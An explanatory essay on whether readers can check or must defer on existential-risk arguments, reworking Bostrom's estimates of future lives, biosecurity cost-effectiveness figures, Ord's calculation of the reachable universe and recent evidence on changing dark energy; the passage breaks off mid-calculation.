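# Checking existential-risk arguments for yourself, or deferring to the experts who make them

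## What do existential-risk arguments ask a reader to accept?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Candidates include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. The academic field that studies these risks is small but influential. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) reports that the field's institutions have received hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists and that its ideas have reached reports by the UN Secretary-General. Many of the field's arguments multiply a very large number of future lives by a very small probability, and few readers could work out such numbers from scratch. Readers can *check* some of them, which means testing a premise or a step by their own calculation or against evidence that does not depend on the estimate's author. For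 the rest they *defer*, which means adopting a belief because someone else holds it, without having assessed the reasons for it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), gave one of the best-known arguments of this type. He claimed that lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least as much as a hundred million human lives. The calculation starts from the people who could live on Earth if humanity never left it. Bostrom supposes that the planet will stay habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time. That makes 10^18 years of human life (a 1 followed by eighteen zeros), or 10^16 lives if each lasts a hundred years. One millionth of one percentage point is 10^-8, or one chance in a hundred million. So:

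10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

Bostrom calls this the most conservative of his estimates, because it leaves out minds that run on computers and the settlement of other planets. Estimates that include both go as high as 10^58 lives.

The hundred million is an *expected value*, the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. Such an action would almost certainly save nobody, but it has a one in a hundred million chance of preserving all 10^16 lives. A reader who treats that chance as equal to saving a hundred million people for certain has accepted a rule for choosing under uncertainty that the multiplication does not support.

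### Three quantities

Arguments of this kind depend on how much is at stake, how likely the catastrophe is, and how much an action changes that likelihood. Bostrom's calculation contains only two numbers, because he states the reduction in percentage points. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, distinguishes such absolute reductions from relative ones. A relative cut of 20 per cent takes a risk from 10 per cent to 8, while an absolute cut of 20 points takes a risk from 30 per cent to 10. Bostrom's absolute reduction of 10^-8 could be a one per cent cut in a one-in-a-million danger, or a cut of one part in ten million in a danger of 10 per cent. The calculation gives the same result in both cases, though the two tasks have little in common.

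All three quantities are visible in a calculation by Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, who asked whether it would pay to spend money against the worst biological attacks and accidents. They put the stake at 10^16 years of human life (ten billion people for a million years), and they supposed that $250 billion would cut the risk by one per cent of its existing level. On their highest estimate, the chance of such an extinction is 2 per cent per century. The cost per year of life is then

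$250 billion ÷ (0.02 × 10^16 × 0.01) = $0.125

or about twelve cents. The figure 10^16 appears here as it does in Bostrom's sum, but it counts years of life where Bostrom counted whole lives. That is a difference of two *orders of magnitude*, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten.

The likelihood is the least settled of the three. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated it by three methods and got results ranging from 2 per cent per century to less than two in a million, a spread of about four orders of magnitude. The estimated cost of saving a year of life therefore ranges from twelve cents to $1,600. Bostrom assumes the effect of an action. He asks what a reduction in risk of 10^-8 would be worth but names no project that would achieve it.

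In a note on his estimates for space settlement, Bostrom says that some inputs are debatable, such as the share of stars with a habitable planet, but that a few orders of magnitude hardly affect a conclusion so large. This is truer of those estimates than of the Earth-bound one. If the number of lives at stake or the assumed reduction in risk is too high by a factor of a thousand, the Earth-bound result falls from a hundred million lives to a hundred thousand.

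### Four kinds of premise

The premises behind these quantities differ in who could check them, and with what.

Anyone with a calculator can check the arithmetic, and it is worth doing even on careful work. Thorstad's working paper reprints the estimates of Millett and Snyder-Beattie, and one row lists a risk of 0.005 per century with a cost of $5.00 per year of life. At that risk, the formula gives 50 cents. The original paper has 0.0005, which does give $5.00, so a zero was dropped in copying. A reader can find that error without knowing any biology, but checking the arithmetic doesn't show whether 0.0005 is a sensible estimate.

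*Measured facts* come from records and instruments. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite an earlier risk assessment's count of 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015 and 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, roughly one of each a year. A historian or security analyst could check the case files. An outsider can at least compare different people's counts, which range from 0.35 to 3.5 incidents a year. Even the measured part of the argument is therefore uncertain by a factor of ten, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that the data are sparse and sometimes controversial.

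*Models that extrapolate from measured facts* extend a pattern beyond the range in which anyone has observed it. No biological attack has killed billions of people, but researchers have found that among attacks with biological and chemical weapons, each tenfold rise in deaths makes an attack about three times rarer. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extend this pattern to attacks that kill more than five billion people, and get a probability of (5 billion)^-0.5, or 0.000014 per attack. A statistician with the casualty data could test how well the pattern fits recorded attacks, but not whether it holds at five billion deaths. The result is also sensitive to the exponent. Using 0.41, the value for wars, gives about 0.0001, seven times as much.

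Bostrom's estimate of a billion habitable years is also an extrapolation, since it depends on how fast the Sun will brighten. But it is much better supported, because astrophysicists can run their own models of the Sun and compare the results with older stars of the same type.

The remaining inputs are *personal judgements*. In their second method, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed a 1 in 10,000 chance that a pandemic started by research on dangerous pathogens would end in an existential catastrophe, and called the figure "somewhat arbitrary". Their 2 per cent came from an informal survey at a conference in Oxford in 2008, and Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe within a century is also a judgement. A reader can ask for the reasons behind such a figure, look at other people's guesses, or try a different number and see how the result changes. Replacing 1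 in 10,000 with 1 in a million raises the cost of a year of life under the second method from $31–$1,600 to $3,100–$160,000.

Moral premises are also judgements. Bostrom explicitly assumes that lives usually have positive value, that the values of separate lives add up, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. No measurement can support or refute them. Philosophers have studied the objections more closely than most people have, but a reader can consider whether the premises are right without instruments or archives.

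One figure can combine several kinds of premise, and a reader can't tell this from the figure alone. The second method begins with a published assessment that put the yearly chance of a pandemic from a laboratory accident in the United States at between 0.002 and 0.1 per cent. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this to allow for deliberate misuse, multiply by four on the assumption that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States, and then multiply by their 1 in 10,000. The result is an annual risk between 1.6 × 10^-8 and 8 × 10^-7, which looks like a measurement. Readers can find the guess in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's paper, which shows every step, but not in a later article that gives only the final range.

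### Deferring on a premise and on a conclusion

Everyone has to defer to others on some questions, because there are too many important ones for one person to study them all, as the essay *Tools for deferring gracefully* points out. Bostrom, for example, takes the figure of a billion habitable years from the philosopher Derek Parfit and cites astronomers on the brightening Sun. A reader needs to know how much of an argument depends on taking someone's word, and whose.

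Suppose one reader takes the billion years on trust but does the multiplication and thinks through the moral premises alone. If astronomers later halve the habitable period, this reader can halve the stake to fifty million lives. A second reader has accepted only Bostrom's conclusion that reducing existential risk should be a dominant concern. This reader has no calculation to adjust when the astronomy changes, and can only keep trusting Bostrom or stop. The second reader has also adopted Bostrom's moral views, perhaps without noticing, whereas the first deferred only to astronomers on a question in their field.

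Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, suggests that people mark which of their beliefs they haven't worked out for themselves. He borrows the idea from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A mathematician who has not yet proved a step can type "sorry", and Lean treats the step as proved and checks the rest. The equivalent for a belief would be a note such as "I believe this because Nick Bostrom says so". People who do this can go on believing the conclusion, and they will know better what sort of news should change their minds. Shlegeris himself was persuaded by a short argument that AI safety research was useful, and he saw only later that it contained hidden assumptions, for instance about how suddenly AI systems would become powerful. He still accepted the conclusion ten years on, but he thinks it was a mistake not to have known that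 the argument was only a sketch.

### Whether readers follow the argument or the author

People who work on these questions disagree about how much readers defer to experts. Some say readers need not defer much, since the arguments are public and simple enough to follow. Others say that in practice readers accept the numbers because of who published them. These views can both be true, since readers may be able to follow the arguments themselves but still rely on the experts.

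Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and about risks from AI, set out the principle behind the first view in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks, a listener does well to believe the geologist. Suppose they then present equally good technical cases, with references that hold up. The geologist's reputation now adds very little, because it mattered only as a sign that good evidence existed, and the listener has the evidence. In the notation of probability, where the bar means "given",

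P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

Yudkowsky requires that the listener be able to understand the argument, and he cautions that an expert is still more likely to know of counter-evidence it leaves out. Bostrom's calculation is about as easy to understand as any argument could be, and Thorstad's criticism illustrates this, since he worked from the published text. He accepts the multiplication as roughly correct but objects that it is misleading, because the 10^-8 refers to the risk over the entire billion years, while people alive today mostly influence the risk in their own century or the next few.

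The economist Robin Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that complete technical cases are rare, and that the arguments people present are often a small part of what convinced them. This matters little for the figure of 10^16 lives, whose inputs are stated, but it is a serious problem for the probabilities. Bostrom reports that estimates of total existential risk this century typically fall between 10 and 20 per cent, and concedes that they "rely heavily on subjective judgment", so a reader who tries to retrace the reasoning behind one may find very little to follow.

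Thorstad expresses the second view in a 2023 blog post, *Epistemics (Part 1: Introduction)*, about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and funds much research on existential risk. He writes that people are much more likely to read and believe the opinions of the movement's celebrities than those of ordinary members, and he worries that people begin to cite celebrity opinions as if they were evidence. Bostrom is prominent enough for his opinions to be treated this way. He directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from its founding in 2005 until it closed in 2024, and his website describes him as one of the most-cited philosophers in the world. Thorstad presents the post as a sketch of topics for later, and he does not measure how many readers accept an estimate because of who made it.

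In *The problem of graceful deference*, a researcher recalls being asked, around 2016, why they were working on decision theory, the study of rational choice. They usually answered with a chain of reasoning about the design of artificial agents. They now wish they had said "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", and had also mentioned their interest in the subject and knowledge of mathematics. The researcher adds that the chain of reasoning was also true and useful, so both argument and authority played a part, but the public explanation mentioned only the argument. This is one person's account of a career choice, and it concerns deference to Yudkowsky, who formulated the principle that argument makes authority nearly redundant.

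*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (2020) reviews how researchers arrive at their probabilities. It finds that in many cases people in the field still cite figures based on poor use of the methods, although more robust estimates exist. Readers who checked would presumably switch to the better figures. The review does not establish whether people keep using the weaker ones out of respect for the authors or because those numbers are already well known.

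Cremer and Kemp argue that abstract definitions, such as one that refers to a loss of humanity's "potential", can bring in moral assumptions without stating them. They also argue that whether the resulting choices look reasonable depends on whether the person judging shares those assumptions. Careful reading alone may not remove this difficulty. They reject much of Bostrom's moral outlook, but they think his explicit commitments make it easier to see what a reader would be agreeing to than the more neutral wording of later writers does.

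## Can a non-specialist work out how much of the universe is within reach?

The only astronomical figure in Bostrom's Earth-bound calculation is how long Earth will remain habitable. The much larger estimates depend on the *cosmic endowment*, the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach and use. Toby Ord (2021) writes in *The Edges of Our Universe* that an interested layperson could calculate the main distances from five measured constants with a spreadsheet. He gives both the constants and his answer, a radius of 16.5 billion light years, so anyone can test the claim.

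### Why expansion limits travel

Distant galaxies are moving away from us, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. According to cosmologists, this is because the space between galaxies is stretching, like a rubber band with marks on it. Gravity holds smaller structures together despite the stretching, so the Milky Way and the 54 other galaxies in its Local Group will stay together while everything outside the group drifts away.

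The *scale factor*, written a, is the size of space relative to its size today. It equals 1 now and will equal 2 when the distances between galaxy groups have doubled. Dividing an ordinary distance by the scale factor gives the *comoving distance*. A galaxy 10 billion light years away today will be 20 billion light years away when a = 2, but its comoving distance will still be 10 billion light years, because comoving distance leaves out the expansion of space.

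Light always covers one light year of ordinary distance per year, but its progress on the map slows down, because at a = 2 each light year travelled is only half a comoving light year. In the standard model of cosmology, *dark energy* (whatever makes the expansion of the universe accelerate) has a constant density, and in the long run a doubles every 12 billion years. Each 12-billion-year period then adds half as much comoving distance as the one before. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never passes 2, light leaving Earth today can never get beyond a certain comoving distance.

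Ord calls the region inside that distance the *affectable universe*. Cosmologists already had a name for its boundary, the event horizon, which they usually define the other way round, as the distance beyond which present-day events will never be visible from Earth.

### Doing the sum

In a short time dt, light covers a comoving distance of c dt / a, where c is the speed of light. The expansion rate H is the growth of the scale factor per unit of time, as a fraction of its present value, so dt = da / (aH). Adding up all the steps from now (a = 1) into the infinite future gives the radius:

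r = ∫ c da / (a² H(a)), from a = 1 to infinity

The expansion rate depends on what the universe contains:

H(a) = H₀ × √(0.000098/a⁴ + 0.308/a³ + 0.692)

The three terms stand for radiation, matter and dark energy, and use Ord's values for their present shares. The matter term has a³ because matter thins out as volume grows. The radiation term has a⁴ because radiation also loses energy as its waves stretch. The dark energy term has no a because the model treats dark energy's density as constant. Today's expansion rate, H₀, is 1/(14.4 billion years), and Ord's fifth constant, the curvature of space, is zero.

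A reader can estimate the radius without a spreadsheet. As a grows, the matter and radiation terms shrink and H falls from H₀ towards √0.692 × H₀, or 0.83 H₀. If H always equalled H₀, the integral would come to 14.4 billion light years, because the area under 1/a² from 1 to infinity is 1. If H were 0.83 H₀ from the start, the answer would be 14.4/0.83, or 17.3 billion. Since H stays between these two values, the true radius must lie between 14.4 and 17.3 billion light years.

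To narrow it down, write x for 1/a. The infinite range of a becomes a range of x from 1 (today) to 0 (the infinite future), and the integral becomes 14.4 billion light years times the average of H₀/H over that range. Five rows are enough:

| x = 1/a | a | H₀/H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 1.103 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.170 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.198 |
| 0 | infinite | 1.202 |

Averaging each neighbouring pair and then averaging the four results gives 1.143. Multiplying that by 14.4 gives 16.46, which rounds to Ord's 16.5. Ord recommends a 6,000-row spreadsheet, but it also covers the past and gives the age of the universe and the size of the observable universe.

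So the claim holds up, though "layperson" here means someone who has seen integrals before and accepts the formula for H(a). In this case, checking can also protect a reader from experts' mistakes. Ord notes that many people, including astrophysicists writing in papers and textbooks, have claimed that nobody could ever affect a galaxy that recedes faster than light. Such galaxies begin at 14.4 billion light years, which is the lower bound in the shortcut above, and the real limit is farther away.

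### From a radius to galaxies and stars

A sphere with a radius of 16,500 million light years has a volume of about 1.9 × 10^13 cubic million light years. Ord uses a density of 0.0009 galaxies per cubic million light years, from a 2016 estimate by the astronomer Christopher Conselice and colleagues, which gives 17 billion galaxies. Ord gets 17.5 billion and rounds it to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty. The same arithmetic supports his figure of about three galaxies a year passing out of reach for good, since the radius shrinks by one light year each year.

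These limits are for a signal travelling at the speed of light, and slower spacecraft would reach less. A craft travelling at a constant half of light speed gets half as far, and because volume grows with the cube of the radius, it can reach only an eighth as many galaxies. At a tenth of light speed, it can reach a thousandth as many.

Keeping up a constant speed is itself a generous assumption. Expansion robs a coasting craft of momentum in proportion to the scale factor, so it slows down relative to the galaxies it passes. This explains much of the gap between Ord's count and an earlier one by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013). They imagined a civilisation that launches probes from the solar system straight at every galaxy within range, and counted 4.1 billion reachable galaxies for a launch at 99 per cent of light speed and 116 million at 50 per cent.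 An extra spreadsheet column for the falling speed, with finer steps for the faster probe, gives these distances:

| Journey | Reach (billion light years) | Galaxies at Ord's density | Armstrong and Sandberg's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light signal | 16.5 | 17 billion | – |
| 99% of light speed at launch, then coasting | 14.2 | 11 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 50% of light speed, kept up throughout | 8.2 | 2.1 billion | – |
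| 50% of light speed at launch, then coasting | 4.3 | 300 million | 116 million |

In both coasting cases, Ord's density would give about 2.6 times as many galaxies as Armstrong and Sandberg count. The constant ratio suggests that the physics is the same in both calculations but the number of galaxies per unit of space differs. That number depends heavily on how many small, faint galaxies one includes. Ord warns that future surveys may find many more of them, which would raise the count but make the average galaxy smaller and fainter.

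Stars are a better measure of usable resources. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put the number within reach at 2 × 10^20 for probes at 99 per cent of light speed and 6 × 10^18 at 50 per cent. Dividing by Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy counts gives about 50 billion stars per galaxy at both speeds. Ord's range for the affectable universe is 10^21 to 10^23 stars. The low end also works out to 50 billion stars per galaxy if there are 20 billion galaxies, so the fivefold gap between Bostrom's higher figure and Ord's minimum comes entirely from the number of galaxies. The high end would require an average of five trillion stars per galaxy. Astronomers usually estimate that the Milky Way, a fairly large galaxy, has 100 to 400 billion.

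Ord's paper contains enough information to test the high end in another way. He puts the total mass-energy of the affectable universe at around 10^53 kg, of which about 31 per cent is matter, and says that dark matter and thin intergalactic gas make up 98 per cent of that matter. Everything else, stars included, then comes to

10^53 kg × 0.31 × 0.02 ≈ 6 × 10^50 kg

The average star in Ord's count has half the Sun's mass, or 10^30 kg, so there can be at most 6 × 10^20 stars. His total is a round number, so the result could be off by about a factor of two, but not by the factor of more than a hundred that 10^23 would require. A reader who wants a single figure has good reason to use about 10^21 or slightly less. Converting a number of stars into a number of lives takes several more assumptions, none of them about cosmology.

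### If dark energy is not constant

Everything so far assumes that the dark energy term stays constant for ever. Ord states this assumption and ends his paper with a section on what happens if it is wrong. The important quantity is w, the *equation-of-state parameter*, which is a substance's pressure divided by its energy density. It is 0 for ordinary matter and −1 for constant dark energy.

The effect of w on the limit takes only a few lines to work out. When a volume V of some substance expands, its energy changes by the pressure times the change in volume:

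d(ρV) = −wρ dV

Here ρ is the energy density. Solving this gives a density proportional to V^−(1+w), and since volume grows as a³,

ρ ∝ a^−3(1+w)

For w = 0 this is the a^−3 of ordinary matter, and for w = −1 it is a constant. H² is proportional to the total density, which in the distant future is dominated by the substance that thins out most slowly. The quantity under the integral, 1/(a²H), then varies as a to the power 3(1+w)/2 − 2. The integral of a power of a out to infinity is finite only if the exponent is less than −1, which here means w < −1/3. If w stays above −1/3, the integral grows without limit, and light leaving Earth would eventually reach any galaxy.

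If w is between −1 and −1/3, there is still a limit, but its distance depends on w. Putting a constant w of −0.8 into the same spreadsheet gives a radius of 23.7 billion light years and about three times the volume for w = −1. If w is below −1, dark energy would grow denser with time and eventually tear galaxies and atoms apart, which cosmologists call the Big Rip.

Even without a limit, the endowment might not be infinite. Ord points out that most matter may decay before anyone reaches it, and that other civilisations could claim part of the territory.

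#### The evidence from DESI and the Dark Energy Survey

Ord wrote in 2021 that measurements put w within about 10 per cent of −1. Since then, results mainly from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona, which maps galaxies in three dimensions, have cast doubt on the assumption that dark energy is constant. Sound waves in the early universe left a preferred spacing between galaxies. Astronomers know its true length, so its apparent size at different distances shows how space has expanded over time. Berkeley Lab's *New DESI Results Strengthen Hints That Dark Energy May Evolve* (March 2025) reported that the first three years of data hinted that dark energy changes over time.

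Physicists grade such hints in sigma (σ). At 3σ, if dark energy were constant, chance alone would produce a discrepancy this large about once in 370 tries. By convention a discovery needs 5σ, or about once in 1.7 million. DESI's distances alone show no strong preference for dark energy that changes over time (*Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal*, 2026). The preference appears when analysts add the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang, and it then depends on which catalogue of type Ia supernovae they use. These supernovae explode with nearly the same brightness, so their apparent brightness indicates their distance.

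*Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) lists DESI's original results. The later figures are in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026). That paper is by the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project with a telescope in Chile.

| Data combined with DESI's distances | DESI's 2025 analysis | Later analyses |
|---|---|---|
| CMB only | 3.1σ | 2.9σ |
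| CMB and Pantheon+ supernovae | 2.8σ | 3.2σ |
| CMB and Union3 supernovae | 3.8σ | 3.4σ |
| CMB and Dark Energy Survey supernovae | 4.2σ | 3.2σ |

The later analyses use partly different CMB data, so the columns are not perfectly comparable. But the spread has narrowed considerably, and the significance of the most striking result has dropped by a full sigma, mostly because the survey's brightness measurements were recalibrated.

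Abbott and colleagues also tested whether dark energy is constant using the survey's full six years of data, which include measurements of how gravity bends the light of some 140 million galaxies. The survey's data alone depart from constant dark energy by 2.2σ, and adding DESI and the CMB raises this to 3.0σ. They then left out each type of data in turn and got between 2.3σ and 3.2σ, always with dark energy weakening today. The result without supernovae was 2.6σ, so a calibration error in the supernova data can't be the whole explanation. These tests share most of their data, so their agreement counts for less than agreement between separate experiments would. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026), reporting on the survey's final results in November, describes them as not quite fitting the leading theory, which seems fair at 3σ.

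Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reported on a new catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovae that also favours changing dark energy. In November, Mukherjee and More (2026), in *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear*, left out the CMB and still found the same preference, at 2.4σ. Their lensing data came from a different telescope, but their distances came from DESI and the recalibrated Dark Energy Survey supernovae. They conclude that the distances drive the signal, so the result is a less independent confirmation than it first appears.

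However, *DDELenS* (2026) cites analyses in which adding galaxy data from BOSS, an older survey, weakens or removes the preference for changing dark energy, even with supernovae included. *Model Predictive Scoring Shows Specific BAO Observations (not SNIa) Drives w0wa Tension* (2026) compares how well changing and constant dark energy predict individual measurements. Among DESI's distances, the whole advantage of changing dark energy comes from a single group of galaxies. The recalibrated supernovae at the same distance favor constant dark energy by almost the same amount. One odd data point can be a statistical fluke or an undetected error, and more data on those galaxies should show which.

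Cosmologists who know all this still disagree. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" by DESI's result, and George Efstathiou of Cambridge as more confident that the team's interpretation is wrong than the team is that it is right. Efstathiou gives the team's odds of a fluke as 1 in 50,000, which corresponds to about 4.3σ, close to the strongest of the 2025 results. At the recalibrated 3.2σ, the odds are nearer 1 in 700. Heymans's quoted reason is that a mature and experienced team made the measurement with the best available equipment. That is a sensible reason to trust the team, but a reader who follows Heymans for that reason is deferring both to her and to the team.

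#### What a changing dark energy would mean for the limit

Even a 5σ result would not settle the size of the affectable universe. The analyses fit the data with a simple formula, w = w₀ + w_a(1 − a), in which a is the scale of the universe relative to today, w₀ is the present value of w, and w_a sets how fast w changes. Abbott and colleagues' best fit to all the data is w₀ = −0.82 and w_a = −0.63. If the formula is extended into the future, w rises above −1/3 once distances have grown by 77 per cent, and the limit on travel disappears. But w then keeps rising for ever, which nobody offers as a physical prediction. The formula is a convenient summary of the past, where a runs from 0 to 1, and there are no data for larger values of a. If w instead levelled off near its present value, the limit would remain and the reachable volume would be roughly three times Ord's estimate.

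Schilling also describes a future in which dark energy weakens until gravity takes over, expansion reverses and everything falls together in a Big Crunch. In a universe without curvature, as in Ord's constants, weakening alone would not cause a collapse. Since H² is proportional to the total density, expansion can stop only if that density falls to zero. That requires dark energy to become negative, which some models allow. In a collapsing universe, light would again have a limited reach, because it would have limited time to travel, and any civilisation's future would be limited too. Present data neither require a collapse nor rule it out.

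DESI has finished its original five-year survey, with more than 47 million galaxies and quasars instead of the planned 34 million. The first dark energy results from the full set are expected in 2027, according to UKRI's *DESI completes 3D map of the Universe and continues exploring*. The European space telescope Euclid should also deliver its first dark energy results that year, according to The Tribune's *Euclid mission data release spans more than 900 million galaxies*. These results may not settle the matter. *Testing ΛCDM versus dynamical dark energy in one year* (2026) cites a projection that DESI and the CMB would reach only 3.9σ even after DESI's planned extension. A discovery would therefore still need supernova data, and recalibrating that data has already changed the answer once.

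### What the reader still takes on trust

The spreadsheet user has to accept the formula for H(a), which comes from general relativity, and the constants that go into it, but can test how much each constant matters without being able to measure any of them. Schilling gives dark energy's share of the universe as 68.3 per cent where Ord has 69.2, and using Schilling's figure increases the radius from 16.5 to 16.6 billion light years. The expansion rate matters more. Ord's value is equivalent to 68 kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is about 3.3 million light years), but measurements based on nearby stars and supernovae give about 73, and cosmologists have not resolved the conflict. The higher rate reduces the radius to 15.3 billion light years and the volume by a fifth. Both changes are much smaller than the disagreement over stars per galaxy, let alone the difference between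 a finite reach and an unlimited one.

The data behind the dark energy dispute are much harder for an outsider to test. Specialists found that the Dark Energy Survey's supernova brightnesses needed recalibrating by going back to the instruments and images, which no spreadsheet could have shown. But an outsider can see how the team works. For their analysis of galaxy positions and lensing, Abbott and colleagues hid the cosmological results from themselves until they had settled their methods, which makes it harder to steer the analysis towards the answer they hoped for. They also promise to release the data once a journal accepts the paper. Other cosmologists will then be able to repeat the fit, and most readers will learn from them whether they got the same result.

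## Where does the figure of 10^58 future lives come from?

Bostrom published the figure in a short box in *Superintelligence* that contains two calculations. In the first, people settle planets around other stars, which gives 10^35 lives. In the second, computers that run on starlight simulate human minds, which gives 10^58. Both use his estimate of 2 × 10^20 reachable stars, and Ord's data support a star count of roughly that size.

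The passage reappeared in March 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Anyone checking the sums needs a copy that keeps the exponents, because some web pages show 10^58 as 1058 or omit it. Bostrom also writes the number out as a 1 followed by 58 zeros. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, gives the same figure of 10^58 lives and the 10^85 computer operations from which it is calculated.

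### Planets full of people

Bostrom supposes that one star in ten has a planet where people could live, perhaps after some engineering. Each planet holds a billion people for a billion years, and each person lives for a century:

2 × 10^20 stars × 0.1 × (10^9 people × 10^9 years ÷ 100 years) = 2 × 10^35 lives

The part in brackets is 10^16, the same number as in his Earth-bound calculation, so the sum amounts to 2 × 10^19 copies of that future Earth. If the probes travel at half the speed of light, they reach 6 × 10^18 stars and the total is 6 × 10^33.

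The ten per cent has some support from astronomy. Bostrom cites a prediction that a third of roughly Sun-like stars have a rocky planet in the habitable zone. Roughly Sun-like stars make up 22.7 per cent of the stars near the Sun, which implies that 7.6 per cent of all stars have such a planet. The billion people per planet is an assumption, but a modest one, since Earth already holds more than eight billion.

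He then raises the total to 10^43 by replacing planets with O'Neill cylinders, huge rotating habitats whose inhabitants live on the inner surface. He doesn't show how he calculated those eight extra orders of magnitude.

### Stars that run computers

The second calculation begins with a Dyson sphere, a system of solar collectors that surrounds a star and captures most of its light. For a star like the Sun, that is on the order of 10^26 watts. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, known as the Landauer limit. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At about room temperature (300 kelvin) it comes to

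1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^-21 joules

The Sun's actual output, 3.8 × 10^26 watts, would therefore pay for 1.3 × 10^47 erasures a second. Bostrom rounds this to 10^47 operations. The rest is multiplication and one division:

10^47 operations per second × 10^20 stars × 10^18 seconds = 10^85 operations

10^18 operations per second × 3 × 10^9 seconds in a century ≈ 10^27 operations per life

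10^85 ÷ 10^27 = 10^58 lives

Without the rounding the answer is about 8 × 10^57, so the arithmetic holds.

Two of the inputs look incompatible at first. Each star is assumed to shine for 10^18 seconds, or 32 billion years, which is several times the Sun's lifetime, but the smaller stars that last so long are much dimmer than the Sun. We can check the figures by comparing the energy the computation needs with the energy a star can radiate. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, a report for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, cites Ord for the claim that less than 0.1 per cent of a star's mass ever becomes starlight. An average star of 10^30 kg can then radiate at most 9 × 10^43 joules. Bostrom's 10^65 operations per star would take 3 × 10^44 joules, which is about three times too much, but a factor of three hardly matters in an estimate as large as 10^58.

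| Input | Value | Kind of premise |
|---|---|---|
| Stars within reach | 2 × 10^20 | Model, using measured constants |
| Stars with a habitable planet | 10% | Measurement, extended to distant galaxies |
| People per planet | 10^9 | Judgement |
| Time a planet stays habitable | 10^9 years | Model |
| Length of a life | 100 years | Judgement |
| Power of a Sun-like star | 10^26 watts | Measurement |
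| Operations per second from that power | 10^47 | Model, plus a judgement about future technology |
| Time a star shines | 10^18 seconds | Model |
| Operations per second for one mind | 10^18 | Judgement, informed by neuroscience |
| A simulated mind is possible and counts as a life | Yes | Judgement |
| Combining the inputs | 10^35 and 10^58 | Arithmetic |

The 10^47 is less certain than its basis in physics suggests. The Landauer limit applies to erased bits, but the 10^18 for a brain counts steps of computation, and on ordinary hardware each step erases many bits. If each step erased a thousand bits, the estimate of 10^58 lives would fall to 10^55. Bostrom points out that computers could also exceed his figure by running colder or using reversible operations that avoid erasing bits. No one has built a Dyson sphere, and Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls for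 harder thinking about what building one would take.

A rival estimate shows how much such choices can change the total. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment*, an online encyclopaedia entry that describes its own method as "extreme handwaving", assumes 10^42 operations per second per star, 10^16 per mind and a billion years per star. It arrives at 10^54 years of life, or 10^52 lives of a century each, a million times fewer than Bostrom's figure. A factor of ten comes from an arithmetic error, since 10^42 divided by 10^16 is 10^26 minds per star and the article has 10^25. The rest comes from its figure for a star's computing power, which is 100,000 times lower than Bostrom's.

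### What simulated minds add to the total

Going from people on planets to minds in computers adds 23 orders of magnitude. Four changes account for nearly all of it:

| Change | Factor |
|---|---|
| Every star is used, not one in ten | 10 |
| Each star is used for 32 billion years, not one billion | 30 |
| The collectors catch all of a star's light, not the share that falls on one planet | 2 billion |
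| Each person needs 3 milliwatts, not a billionth of the sunlight that falls on an Earth-like planet (170 million watts) | 60 billion |

The product is about 4 × 10^22, and the remaining difference comes from Bostrom's rounding. The three milliwatts come from multiplying 10^18 operations per second by the Landauer limit. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so Bostrom's simulated brain is about 7,000 times more efficient than a real one.

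Biological people could also benefit from some of these changes if they lived in artificial habitats around every star. Bostrom estimates 10^43 lives for such habitats, and simulated minds add 15 orders of magnitude to that figure, rather than 23. That is still far more than any other single assumption adds. The disputes over dark energy and the number of galaxies mostly concern factors of less than ten, unless the limit on travel disappears altogether.

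The figure assumes that a brain can be simulated and that the simulation would have experiences. Engineers could settle the first point by simulating a brain. The second would be much harder to settle, because a simulation that behaved exactly like the original person would report having experiences whether or not it had them. Newberry supports the digital scenario with surveys in which most machine-learning experts expected AI to match human workers eventually, but concedes that such systems need not be people in the moral sense, so a reader can accept the surveys and still give 10^58 future lives a low probability.

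### Lives that could exist and lives to expect

Bostrom's figures describe how many people *could* exist if everything went well and a civilisation used its resources to support them. Newberry set out to estimate the expected number of future people, and found no serious earlier attempt to do so.

The most cautious part of Newberry's report concerns a humanity that never leaves Earth. With 11 billion people alive at a time, lives of a century and a future of a million years, the sum is

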